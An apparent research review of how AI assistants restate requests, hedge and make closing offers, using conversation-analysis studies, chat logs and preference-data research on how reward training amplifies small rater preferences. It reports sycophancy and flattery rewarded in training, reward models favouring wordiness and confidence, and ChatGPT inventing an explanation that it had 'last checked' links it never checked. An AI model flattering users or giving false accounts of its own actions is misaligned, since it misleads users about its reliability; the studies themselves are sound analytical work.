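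Helpline staff use restatements to check that they have understood, and sometimes to steer the conversation. *Do I understand you right then?* (Thell, 2022) examines 56 anonymous text chats with a Swedish municipality's social services. These chats are closer to an assistant's conversations than phone calls are, because the counsellors had only the user's typed words to go on. In 26 of the chats, the counsellor restated the user's first request before going further, and in about a third of all the chats, the counsellor went straight to the answer.

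Answering immediately sometimes went wrong. One user wanted old records but couldn't remember where the family had lived at the time. The counsellor told the user to contact the municipality where the family had lived, and the user had to explain the problem again. In another chat, a mother wrote at length about a divorce, custody and a father who said he would travel away with their child. The counsellor took more than a minute to write a summary and ended it with "do I understand you right then?" The counsellor waited for her to reply yes before explaining how the parents could get help to make an agreement.

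Some of these checks caught mistakes. One user had mentioned a relative and later a friend, and the counsellor took them for two people. The user replied, "It is the same friend." When counsellors restated an ambiguous detail like this one, users usually corrected them.

Users never rejected a restatement that recast their situation in social services' terms. The mother had described a conflict in which she was in the right, and the counsellor's summary turned it into a matter for both parents to settle together. Thell suggests users may have accepted such versions because they made the problem sound like one social services could help with. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the counsellor understood, though a correction is still good evidence of a misunderstanding. In *Information giving or problem discussion?*, Stommel (2016) found a similar mixture in Dutch chats about alcohol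 and drugs, where some restatements cleared up a vague question and others opened the possibility of discussing the client's problem.

A restatement can also show someone that you have taken in what they said. One 17-year-old told the Swedish service that they wanted to contact social services but were afraid to. The counsellor offered a telephone number, which missed the point. After the user repeated the fear, the counsellor wrote that contacting social services felt scary to the user, but that the user still felt they should do it. This restatement added almost no information, but it corrected the earlier reply. The user agreed with it, and the counsellor began asking what they already knew about social services.

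To serve as a check, a restatement should contain an interpretation that could be wrong, and the other person should be able to correct it before much depends on it. An assistant that restates a request and answers it in the same message has already acted on its interpretation. The restatement can still be of some use if it states an assumption. For example, "Assuming the eggs come straight from the fridge" gives a cook something to check, unlike a repetition of the question.

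### Three functions of hedges

The linguist George Lakoff popularised the term "hedge" in the early 1970s for expressions such as "sort of", which make the boundaries of a category fuzzier or sharper. A penguin is "sort of" a bird, but it would be odd to say that of a robin. Linguists have since distinguished approximators, which change the content of a statement ("about ten minutes"), from shields, which change how firmly the speaker backs it ("ten minutes, I think"). *Hedged testimony*, a philosophy paper, compares "The corgi splooted" (lay flat with its back legs stretched out) with "The corgi splooted, I think", which reports the same event with less confidence.

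Hedges can express real doubt about a fact. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, analysed doctors talking to each other in a large children's intensive-care unit. They found that the doctors were highly uncertain about the medicine itself, not only about emotional and ethical matters. *Hedged testimony* cites their work for a rate of one hedge every fifteen seconds. The doctors had a lot to be unsure about, so the rate alone doesn't show that their hedging was a verbal tic.

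A hedge can also soften a social act when the speaker has no doubt about the facts. Jane has left a book in Edgerton's drawing room, and she knows from an earlier call that his family doesn't want visitors. She asks, "D'you think I could just pop over and come and get it". After a full second he says "Yes why not?", and she promises to be in and out and to tell her driver to stay in the car. Jane knows which book she wants and where it is, so her hedges concern the imposition. Bea's "I don't think I can make it" softens a refusal by wording it as a doubtful prediction.

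Speakers can also hedge to protect themselves from blame. An adviser who is certain that a form is due on Friday might still say "as far as I'm aware", so that nobody can complain if it turns out to be Thursday. Roca-Cuberes, drawing on earlier work by Heritage, notes that professionals tend to be cautious about taking a firm position on matters that concern their clients. They may fear blame, but they may also know of complications that their clients don't.

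One way to tell these functions apart is to imagine a different situation. A doctor who was hedging out of doubt should stop once the test results come back. Jane would keep hedging however much she knew about the book, but she would have little reason to if Edgerton had begged her to visit. The adviser would drop "as far as I'm aware" if nobody could hold the adviser responsible for the date. Transcripts rarely allow such a clean comparison, and a single hedge can serve more than one function.

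A hedge about a fact helps the listener most when it identifies what is uncertain, as in "Ten minutes, or a little longer for very large eggs". A general warning that things vary may protect only the speaker.

### Applying the tests to the egg reply

The answer, "ten minutes in boiling water is enough", is the only part of the reply that a human analyst would see a clear reason for, because the question called for it.

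The restatement of the request has no such justification. The assistant isn't selecting from a longer account, offering an interpretation the user might dispute, or asking for confirmation, and the user hasn't expressed a worry that needs acknowledging. The closing summary isn't justified either. People do sum up to close a topic, but this summary repeats the single short sentence before it.

The hedge is partly justified, since cooking times do vary with the size of the egg and with altitude. But "Cooking times can vary, but generally speaking" names neither cause, and a time that someone has asked for doesn't need softening. The wording would suit a speaker who wanted protection from blame, but we can't tell from it whether the assistant acquired it for that purpose.

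The recipe offer fails the tests derived from human offers. The user has shown no need for recipes and may already know what the egg is for. The assistant makes the offer before the user has accepted the answer, and accepting the offer would take more of the user's time than the assistant's.

Small changes to the conversation would make every one of these moves reasonable.

| Move | A situation in which it would fit |
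|---|---|
| Restatement of the request | The user sends three muddled paragraphs about eggs for a picnic, and the assistant checks its understanding before it answers. |
| Hedge | The user mentions living high in the mountains, and the assistant says that the egg may need a few minutes more. |
| Summary of the answer | The answer runs to a page, with different times for several kinds of egg. |
| Follow-up offer | The user adds, "I have two dozen of these to use up by Friday." |

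These judgments are based only on what came before each move. Conversation analysts would also look at the next turn, but the example ends before the user replies. A reply of "Oh yes, please" would show that the recipes were welcome, even though the original question gave the assistant no particular reason to offer them.

The same tests help distinguish two kinds of imitation. An assistant that had learned when people offer help should make more offers after "the shells keep tearing" than after a plain question about cooking times, while one that had learned only the wording would make them about equally often after both.

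## Transcripts of assistants: how often the habits occur and how users respond

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to count how often a habit occurs across thousands of replies and to see what users typed next, if anything.

### Counting a habit

Wu and colleagues propose two rates, incidence and unwarranted incidence, and disagreement between annotators can make the second uncertain. If a researcher finds 20 closing offers in 100 replies, incidence is 0.20. Two annotators might agree that 12 of the offers are unnecessary and 3 are fine, but disagree about the other 5. Unwarranted incidence is then between 0.12 and 0.17, depending on how many of those 5 are unnecessary. Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report how well annotators agreed and which cases they never settled.

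The share of replies that contain a habit is a good measure for closing offers, since a reply rarely has more than one. It works less well for hedges. If one assistant hedges once in every 50-word reply and another hedges four times in every 400-word reply, both have an incidence of 1.00. The second uses four times as many hedges per reply but half as many per thousand words, so a researcher has to say which of these figures matters to the reader.

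The researcher also has to know which model wrote the replies, and the name may not be enough to identify it. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a version less prone to repetition, under the same name. Someone who collected replies that week without recording the time could have mixed replies from the two versions.

Few people have made such counts for current models. Wu and colleagues searched for evidence on eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Much of what they found came from individual users, often without the full prompt or reply. Developers' own figures tend to measure something else. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy (excessive praise, agreement or apology) on a scale from 1 to 10, against 1.77 for Opus 5. That average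 comes from about 4,000 automated test investigations per model and doesn't measure how many everyday replies end with an offer.

### What logs of older models show

More detailed counts exist for models that are now old. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied grounding, which is how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. They used logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, the people whose chats make up the original collection got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for sharing them. For comparison, the researchers added MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another. A language model labelled the turns, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably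 well on a sample.

| Share of turns that… | AI assistants | Their users | People playing an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for or give clarification | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| say more than the other person reasonably asked for | 45% | 0% | 5% |

The second row is more striking. A user who asks for a story might also get a plan for the story, which Shaikh and colleagues count as an over-response because it answers a question the user hasn't asked yet. Adding three recipes to the answer about boiling eggs would also be an over-response. Offering to suggest recipes is at least shorter, so an assistant that replaced its over-responses with offers would save users some reading.

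Shaikh and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But the humans in that comparison are the users, who were often clarifying something the assistant had written. People who played the assistant clarified at the same 2% rate as the models. The threefold gap is therefore between users and assistants, not between human and artificial assistants. The matching rates don't prove that the models asked often enough, because the tasks differed between the datasets.

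The earlier *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made the fairer comparison, because it compared human and model turns at the same points in the same conversations. It used 300 conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. At each point where the human supporter, teacher or fundraiser had spoken, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own next turn. The tested models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification request, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 did so in 11%. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did. A "follow-up question" here asks the other person to say more, as in "Are you happy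 about the new position?", unlike a follow-up offer.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about acknowledgements comes from how they define them. In the 2023 study, the model acknowledged the other person in about 1% of emotional-support turns, compared with 13% for people. In the 2025 study, the models acknowledged too much. The first study counted only turns that consisted entirely of an acknowledgement, such as "I see." The second also counted acknowledgements inside longer replies, including ones that repeat the request, such as "I can help you write a story." Shaikh and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the models' acknowledgements give users a false sense that the model has understood.

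Models also seem to echo too much when they imitate ordinary conversation. Tantucci and Sparvoli, in *AI, be less 'stereotypical'*, asked ChatGPT to reproduce phone calls between Chinese family members and compared the results with recordings of real calls. Real relatives do echo each other. When a daughter said of her coursework that everyone does their own, her mother answered, "Every person does something like this." ChatGPT's invented relatives reused each other's phrasing and acknowledged each other's remarks even more, and their vocabulary was narrower. Since ChatGPT wrote both sides, the result shows how it writes dialogue, not how it answers users, but it still suggests that a model can learn a habit from people and exaggerate it.

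Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. A forecasting model predicted whether each user would go on to correct, clarify or extend the request, and an assistant scored a point for asking the appropriate kind of question, or for not asking one when none was needed. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost never asked questions, scoring 96% on requests that needed none and 2% on the rest.

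Whether that is a fault depends on the request. One user pasted in code with no instructions, so any assistant would have to ask what to do with it. Another asked, "What causes tailbone pain?" The test counts this as a request that needs clarification, but a short list of common causes would help most people who ask it. Giving the list would probably fit OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which favours a robust answer over a trivial question.

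Some newer tools do ask clarifying questions. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of Copilot Researcher, which asks them after an initial query, but cautions that such wording may not always reflect a shared understanding. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the related concern that people who have answered an assistant's questions may feel better understood and so check its answer less carefully, even when the answer is wrong.

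### What users do with an assistant's proposal

Chen and colleagues, who used 160 scenarios to test whether assistants can tell agreement from silence, also studied how real users respond to proposals. They sampled 1,796 English conversations from a later and larger release of WildChat. Among 9,410 assistant turns that users replied to, they found 395 proposals, about one for every 24 turns.

| What the user did next | Proposals | Share |
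|---|---|---|
| Went along with it without saying yes | 163 | 41.3% |
| Neither acknowledged it nor built on it | 96 | 24.3% |
| Revised it | 85 | 21.5% |
| Said yes | 29 | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 14 | 3.5% |
| Said yes within limits | 8 | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues define a proposal as a choice that the assistant initiates about how it will proceed, so "I'll give all the times for large eggs" would count, and "You should buy a kitchen timer" would not. Some closing offers may fit this definition, but so do many decisions in the middle of a task, and the published counts don't separate them. The table therefore doesn't show how many users want the extra help in a closing offer, such as recipes.

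In chat, users passed over about seven proposals for every one they rejected. Passing over one is not always a refusal, since the user may have skimmed the reply and missed the proposal.

The largest group, implicit acceptance, is also the hardest to interpret. In one of the study's constructed examples, an assistant proposes registering the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user has gone along with this registration but hasn't said anything about the next one. Chen and colleagues put 40 such replies into conversation histories and tested what an assistant did when a similar occasion arose later. It acted on the arrangement without asking in 31% of cases after implicit acceptance, the same rate as when the user had ignored the proposal, and in 43% after an explicit yes.

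The WildChat sample also leaves out anyone who read a proposal and closed the window, because Chen and colleagues used only conversations with at least three user messages, and only assistant turns that got a reply. Suppose an assistant makes 100 closing offers, 70 users leave, and 15 of the 30 who reply accept. Uptake is 50% among those who replied but 15% among all who received an offer. The difference could be especially large for closing offers, because they come when many people already have what they wanted.

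Users may also respond differently to proposals from current assistants, which can carry out more of what they propose than the older models in these transcripts could. The description of *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the unfiltered version of the larger release, lists about 4.7 million conversations with ChatGPT. Fewer than 3% are with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering.

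### Why a longer conversation may not show interest

A user who keeps writing after an offer has not necessarily taken it up. In a small study, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked an assistant for help with something they might buy, most often a place to stay. In 23 of them, the user wrote again after the first message, but only 18 of these users wrote about the same purchase. The other five had moved on to something else. Counting all 23 as continued interest in the purchase would overstate that interest by 27.8%.

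Tannenbaum found 47 messages that stayed on the subject, in which users asked about things like prices, cancellation terms and other options. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance. Even in these messages, no user said they had bought anything or given up on buying, and some may well have booked a room on another site soon afterwards.

This was a convenience sample of conversations from 2023 to 2025, from a company that helps brands improve their visibility in AI answers. A single AI assistant labelled the conversations, and no human checked the labels. The 27.8% therefore shouldn't be applied to other logs, but any measure that counts turns will include turns about something else.

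Users also write again because the assistant got something wrong. In the 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues, corrections and rewordings of earlier requests made up about 23% of users' turns with AI assistants, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. In WildChat, corrections and rewordings made up 12% of users' opening turns, but 30% of the turns that came straight after another correction or rewording. Hard requests could explain part of the difference, since they are likely to go wrong more than once.

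*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes a WildChat conversation in which a user wanted a link to the driver page for an Acer laptop and ChatGPT kept supplying links that didn't work. By the fifteenth turn the user had given up and wrote the complaint that Erdal used as the title. ChatGPT apologised, then added that if the user had any specific questions in the future, "I will do my best to assist you." Measured by conversation length, this user would look highly engaged. The offer would also raise ChatGPT's incidence of such offers, and most annotators would surely call it unwarranted.

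### How people greet, correct and leave machines

Analysts can use their methods for studying phone calls to find out whether people treat an assistant's turns as they would a person's. If people do, a closing offer could put some pressure on them to answer.

In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian students chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. Students had to type a DONE command to finish, and in 68 of the 96 conversations they typed it without any goodbye. Another 5 conversations had a single closing turn, and 23 had a pre-closing followed by a farewell, much like the phone calls that Schegloff and Sacks described. There were 4 of these fuller closings on the first day, 10 on the second and 9 on the third.

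On the first day, BlenderBot responded to one student's remark about studying English linguistics with a comment on how badly paid nurses are, and the student typed DONE, the command for ending the chat. On the second day, the same student apologised for having to leave, said it had been nice talking, and returned the chatbot's good wishes. Dombi and colleagues think that people took more care over leaving when the conversation had made sense. Their excerpts fit this, but the researchers don't report a count. The command may also have worked as a goodbye, since typing it signalled that the conversation was over.

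The instructions, which told the students to introduce themselves and get to know the chatbot, probably encouraged the greetings. People with a practical task tend to be brisker. *How do AI and human users interact?*, by Ahn, Kim and colleagues, studied 200 calls from 2022 in which an automated agent answered customers of a Korean phone company. The agent greeted each caller by name and suggested a full sentence as a model. About 10% of callers followed the suggestion, 12% said nothing, and more than half just gave keywords. In *Openings and closings in human-human versus human-spoken dialogue system conversations* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2024), 47 learners of English did a role-play with both a person and a machine. They focused more on the task and made less social conversation with the machine than with the person.

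Conversation analysts use "repair" for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) describes one type, third-position repair, in which a speaker realises from the response that the other person has misunderstood, and clarifies, for example by saying "No, I meant a soft yolk". This type is especially relevant to chat because assistants usually answer without checking what the user meant, so the reply is often the user's first sign of a misunderstanding.

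Erdal studied how users respond to false statements in 24 WildChat conversations. Some users contradicted the assistant with what they knew, and some tested it with questions whose answers they already had. Others asked whether it had made something up or deceived them, or complained to it directly. The laptop user called ChatGPT a "robot" and "mister" in the same sentence. Erdal suggests that users treat chatbots partly as faulty instruments and partly as agents accountable for their actions. He searched for conversations with prolonged trouble, so these cases can't show how common such complaints are. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, a 2024 master's thesis from the University of Washington, similarly found that non-expert users tended to treat the system as human and struggled to understand what it could do.

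These studies suggest that people can treat an assistant's turns as social acts but drop the courtesies easily, especially when they want something done or the replies stop making sense. A closing offer from an assistant probably puts less pressure on most users than the same offer from a person would. None of the studies measured that pressure, and the students, phone customers and annoyed ChatGPT users in them used very different systems.

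Voice assistants have to judge when a person has finished speaking, a problem that typing removes. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed videos of visitors talking to a museum robot in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while playing cards or reading the paper. Both systems seemed to rely on silence to detect the end of a turn, so any audible speech could set off another reply. Even "uh huh", which normally tells a speaker to carry on, could make the machine stop and start a new turn. People adjusted what they said, and when, to avoid this. In a phone call, an "okay" after an answer can help end the conversation, but with these systems it could produce more talk. Voice logs may therefore contain turns that nobody wanted.

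Researchers can test directly whether a model recognises the end of an exchange. *NC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests based on conversation analysis, includes messages that signal that an exchange may be complete and others, such as "never mind", that cancel an earlier request. A user who types "never mind" needs no new answer, so an assistant that offers alternatives has misread the message.

### Why the same closing line can have different causes

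A log doesn't show what caused an assistant's closing line. For example, an assistant that recommends some software and offers to start a free trial may only be following the system prompt.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) shows how a prompt could produce such a line. The study ran five sales scenarios with and without instructions to act as a seller. All five replies proposed a concrete next step with the instructions, compared with two without them. The proposals made with the instructions included a trial, a quote and a booking. One reply offered to ship a cable, although the model had no shipping tool. With only five pairs, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.25). Because two replies proposed a next step without seller instructions, a reader who saw such an offer in a log couldn't infer that the company had asked for it.

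Logs usually don't include system prompts. Shaikh and colleagues had no access to Bing Chat's system prompts and acknowledge that such prompts can greatly shape replies. Some of the over-responses they counted in Bing Chat could therefore come from Microsoft's instructions rather than the model's training.

Asking an assistant why it has a habit doesn't help establish the cause. When the laptop user complained about the broken links, ChatGPT suggested that the address might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal argues that a model produces an explanation because the user has asked for one, and that it has no record of why it wrote the earlier reply. If a user asks an assistant why it always ends with a question, and it answers that it was trained to keep people talking, that answer is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's explanation for the broken links.

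Users' reactions are also an unreliable guide. Erdal describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people asked someone they believed was a therapist yes-or-no questions about personal matters. The answers were random, but participants treated them as considered advice and often explained what the therapist had meant. Similarly, if an assistant makes the same offer after every reply, the offer will sometimes come at the right moment, and a grateful user may conclude that the assistant noticed a need.

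Transcripts are better evidence of a cause when researchers can compare two sets that differ in only one respect, as in the sales scenarios. Researchers could test the effect of a training reward in the same way if a developer released its model's replies to identical requests from just before and after it changed the reward. Public logs such as WildChat rarely allow such a comparison, because the users, their requests and the models all change over time.

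## Preference data and reward models: which habits raters reward

Preference data record which of two replies raters chose. They are better evidence of what an assistant's training rewarded than transcripts, which show only what the assistant wrote, because researchers can count how often raters chose the reply with a particular habit. The largest developers keep most of their data private, so nearly all of this evidence comes from public datasets and from reward models that anyone can download.

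### How a slight preference can become a strong habit

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two replies, A and B, into the chance that a rater will choose A:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the scores, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the gap between the scores matters. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the gap is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

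During reinforcement learning, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to earn high scores, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the replies that the trained model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight λ sets the cost of each unit of change. For any one request, the best possible result is:

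new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(R ÷ λ) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, is meant to produce the same result but trains the assistant on the rated pairs without a separate reward model.

Training can turn a slight rater preference into a frequent habit. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose the reply with a closing offer in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies. The reward gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an offer by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A starting model that makes offers in 20% of its replies has odds of 0.25. Training raises these odds to about 1.86, so the model then makes offers in about 65% of its replies. If λ is 0.05, it makes them in about 93%.

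The penalty determines where the increase stops. With λ at 0.1, going from 20% to 65% adds 0.090 to the average reward and 0.048 to the penalty. Going on to 93% would add another 0.056 to the reward but another 0.078 to the penalty.

| Share of matched comparisons that offers win | Replies with an offer after training, λ = 0.1 | Replies with an offer after training, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | under 1% |
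| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 65% | 93% |

This calculation assumes that replies with and without an offer are otherwise equally good, that raters like offers equally for every request, that the reward model learns the gap exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible result. It also assumes that the starting model makes offers 20% of the time on each request. If it always made one on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, training would change nothing, because multiplying a zero probability by any number leaves it at zero. The scale of the scores matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

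The percentages therefore don't predict how any real assistant will behave, but they show how a preference too weak for a rater to notice could produce a habit that most users notice.

### Length and restatement

Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small models on three public datasets and measured the length of the models' replies in tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces.

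| Dataset | Source of the choices | Longer reply won | Average length before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to questions | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | Automatic labels, with one reply written to be worse | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens |

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer about as often as the imaginary raters chose replies with offers, and training more than doubled the length of the replies. To check whether the replies had also improved, Singhal and colleagues compared rewards among replies of similar length. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

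They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored replies only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting replies over those from the starting model 56% of the time, close to the 58% for replies from a model trained with the real reward model. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

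Tripling the penalty weight λ from 0.04 to 0.12 shortened WebGPT replies to 120 tokens but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Changing the data worked better on Stack. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often, the trained model wrote shorter replies than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to those from standard training.

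Longer replies often contain more information, so raters may have good reason to choose them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness from those of the rest of the reply. For each feature, a language model rewrote replies to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the risk of mistaking side effects of rewriting for effects of the feature. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

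They compared those judgements with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as graders. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases and chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with reward models' choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply contained jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances like this one into stronger preferences, which would add to the amplification in the formula above.

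They corrected this by creating new pairs in which only the losing reply had the feature, then training the reward models further. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general test. The improvement was large for vagueness and jargon but only 3.4 percentage points for length. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly, because the reward models hadn't been overvaluing either. A developer could treat closing offers the same way, but should first check that its reward model rewards them more than people do.

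None of these tests isolates restatement, because the wordier replies often also included new details, such as how many minutes a day to exercise. Two smaller tests come closer, but their results conflict.

In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest, above "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". The example covers only one question and one reward model, which was trained in an unusual way.

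Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 96 answers to questions about images. They added "Based on the visual information in the image" to the start and an empty sentence to the end, and changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be". The average score from each of three AI graders rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from starting averages of 2.1 to 2.4. The opening phrase functions much like repeating a request, but its own effect is unknown because they made all the edits together.

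### Agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed choices between replies in the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's public preference data. They labelled each pair for 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted which reply raters preferred when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

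*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with those data and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a user correctly says that eggs take longer to boil in the mountains, for example, raters should prefer the reply that agrees.

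The newer result suggests that preference data still rewards agreement, but mainly in certain subjects and kinds of request. An audit of offers could miss similar differences if it averaged over all requests, since raters may like an offer after "I have two dozen of these to use up by Friday" and dislike it after a plain question about cooking times.

In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering version of a response about half the time, while general-purpose models used as graders chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that replaced human raters with such a model might therefore unintentionally train a more flattering assistant.

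### Vocabulary

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward followed up their earlier work on words like "delve" with an experiment on raters. They first compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which includes preference training. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4.3 times, while the later version used them 51.4 and 124.9 times.

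These increases show that the habit entered after pretraining, but not at which stage. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters favour the words. They built 30 pairs of abstracts on the same topics and of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious examples because readers might recognise them. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, where companies often recruit raters. About 90% of participants came from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the version with more of the words.

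A preference of that size could matter after training, as the 52% row in the table of offers shows. But the evidence for it is weaker than the main test (p < 0.01) suggests, because that test treated every rating as independent even though the same people rated many pairs and everyone saw the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounted for this and also gave 52.4%, but it tested whether that figure differed from zero rather than from 50%, the result expected if raters had no preference. Based on the published figures, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 50% is within the margin of error.

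"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet abstracts containing many of the overused words won only 46.6% of the time when "nuanced" was one of them, compared with 54.5% when it wasn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" seems to do. Or something other than rater preference may have made the model use it so often. The experiment is compatible with raters' preferences causing the overuse of some words, but it doesn't establish the cause for any particular word.

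### Hedges

Studies of hedging seem to contradict each other. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, paired with typical openings for an answer. Plain wording such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average. Confident wording such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful wording such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful wording means the plain version would win more than 99% of comparisons.

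People's choices were much less lopsided. In the datasets used to train that reward model, doubtful wording appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have amplified people's mild dislike of doubtful wording, although the comparison isn't exact because the datasets cover far more than capital cities. Zhou and colleagues also found that models without preference training used more doubtful than confident wording, and that the pattern reversed in models with it.

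Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias when replies included a numerical confidence score. They added a high score, from 7 to 10, to one copy of each reply and a low score, from 0 to 3, to another. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the reply. The researchers then trained reward models to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. An assistant trained with the corrected model gave more accurate confidence scores, and its answers were no less accurate overall.

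Liang and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in VLFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated replies to questions about images. To limit the effect of length, the audit used only pairs of replies whose word counts differed by at most 15%. Preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected replies (2,664 versus 1,794). The share of replies with at least one hedge differed less (60.6% versus 55.5%), so much of the difference in hedge counts came from preferred replies that hedged repeatedly.

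After DPO on these choices, a small image model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before across three sets of test questions. The researchers counted hedges per reply, so longer replies could account for part of the increase. When they relabelled the data using a score for how well the image supported each reply, preferred and rejected replies contained almost equal numbers of hedges (a ratio of 1.02). This suggests that the original difference came from GPT-4V's ratings, not from better replies naturally hedging more.

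| Rater | Task | Kind of hedge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Questions, summaries and conversation | "I think", "perhaps" | Slightly less common in chosen texts |
| Reward model trained on those choices | Capital cities | "I think it's" | Much lower score |
| Several reward models | A broad mix of requests | A low confidence number | Lower score |
| GPT-4V | Questions about images | "appears to be", "suggesting" | 1.48 times as common in preferred replies |

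The type of rater could explain part of the conflict. GPT-4V may reward a cautious style that people find mildly annoying. But the difference isn't simply between human and AI raters, because the reward models that penalised doubt were also AI systems. They had learned from earlier choices, many made by people, whereas GPT-4V was a general-purpose model following grading instructions.

The task could matter as much. A photograph may leave doubt about what an object is, whereas an assistant either knows the capital of a country or doesn't. If a photograph contains no bottle, someone checking for invented objects might also reasonably forgive "there appears to be a bottle" more readily than "there is a bottle". In the test with 96 edited answers, the graders had marked more than half of the originals as containing made-up content, so adding doubt may have improved some of them.

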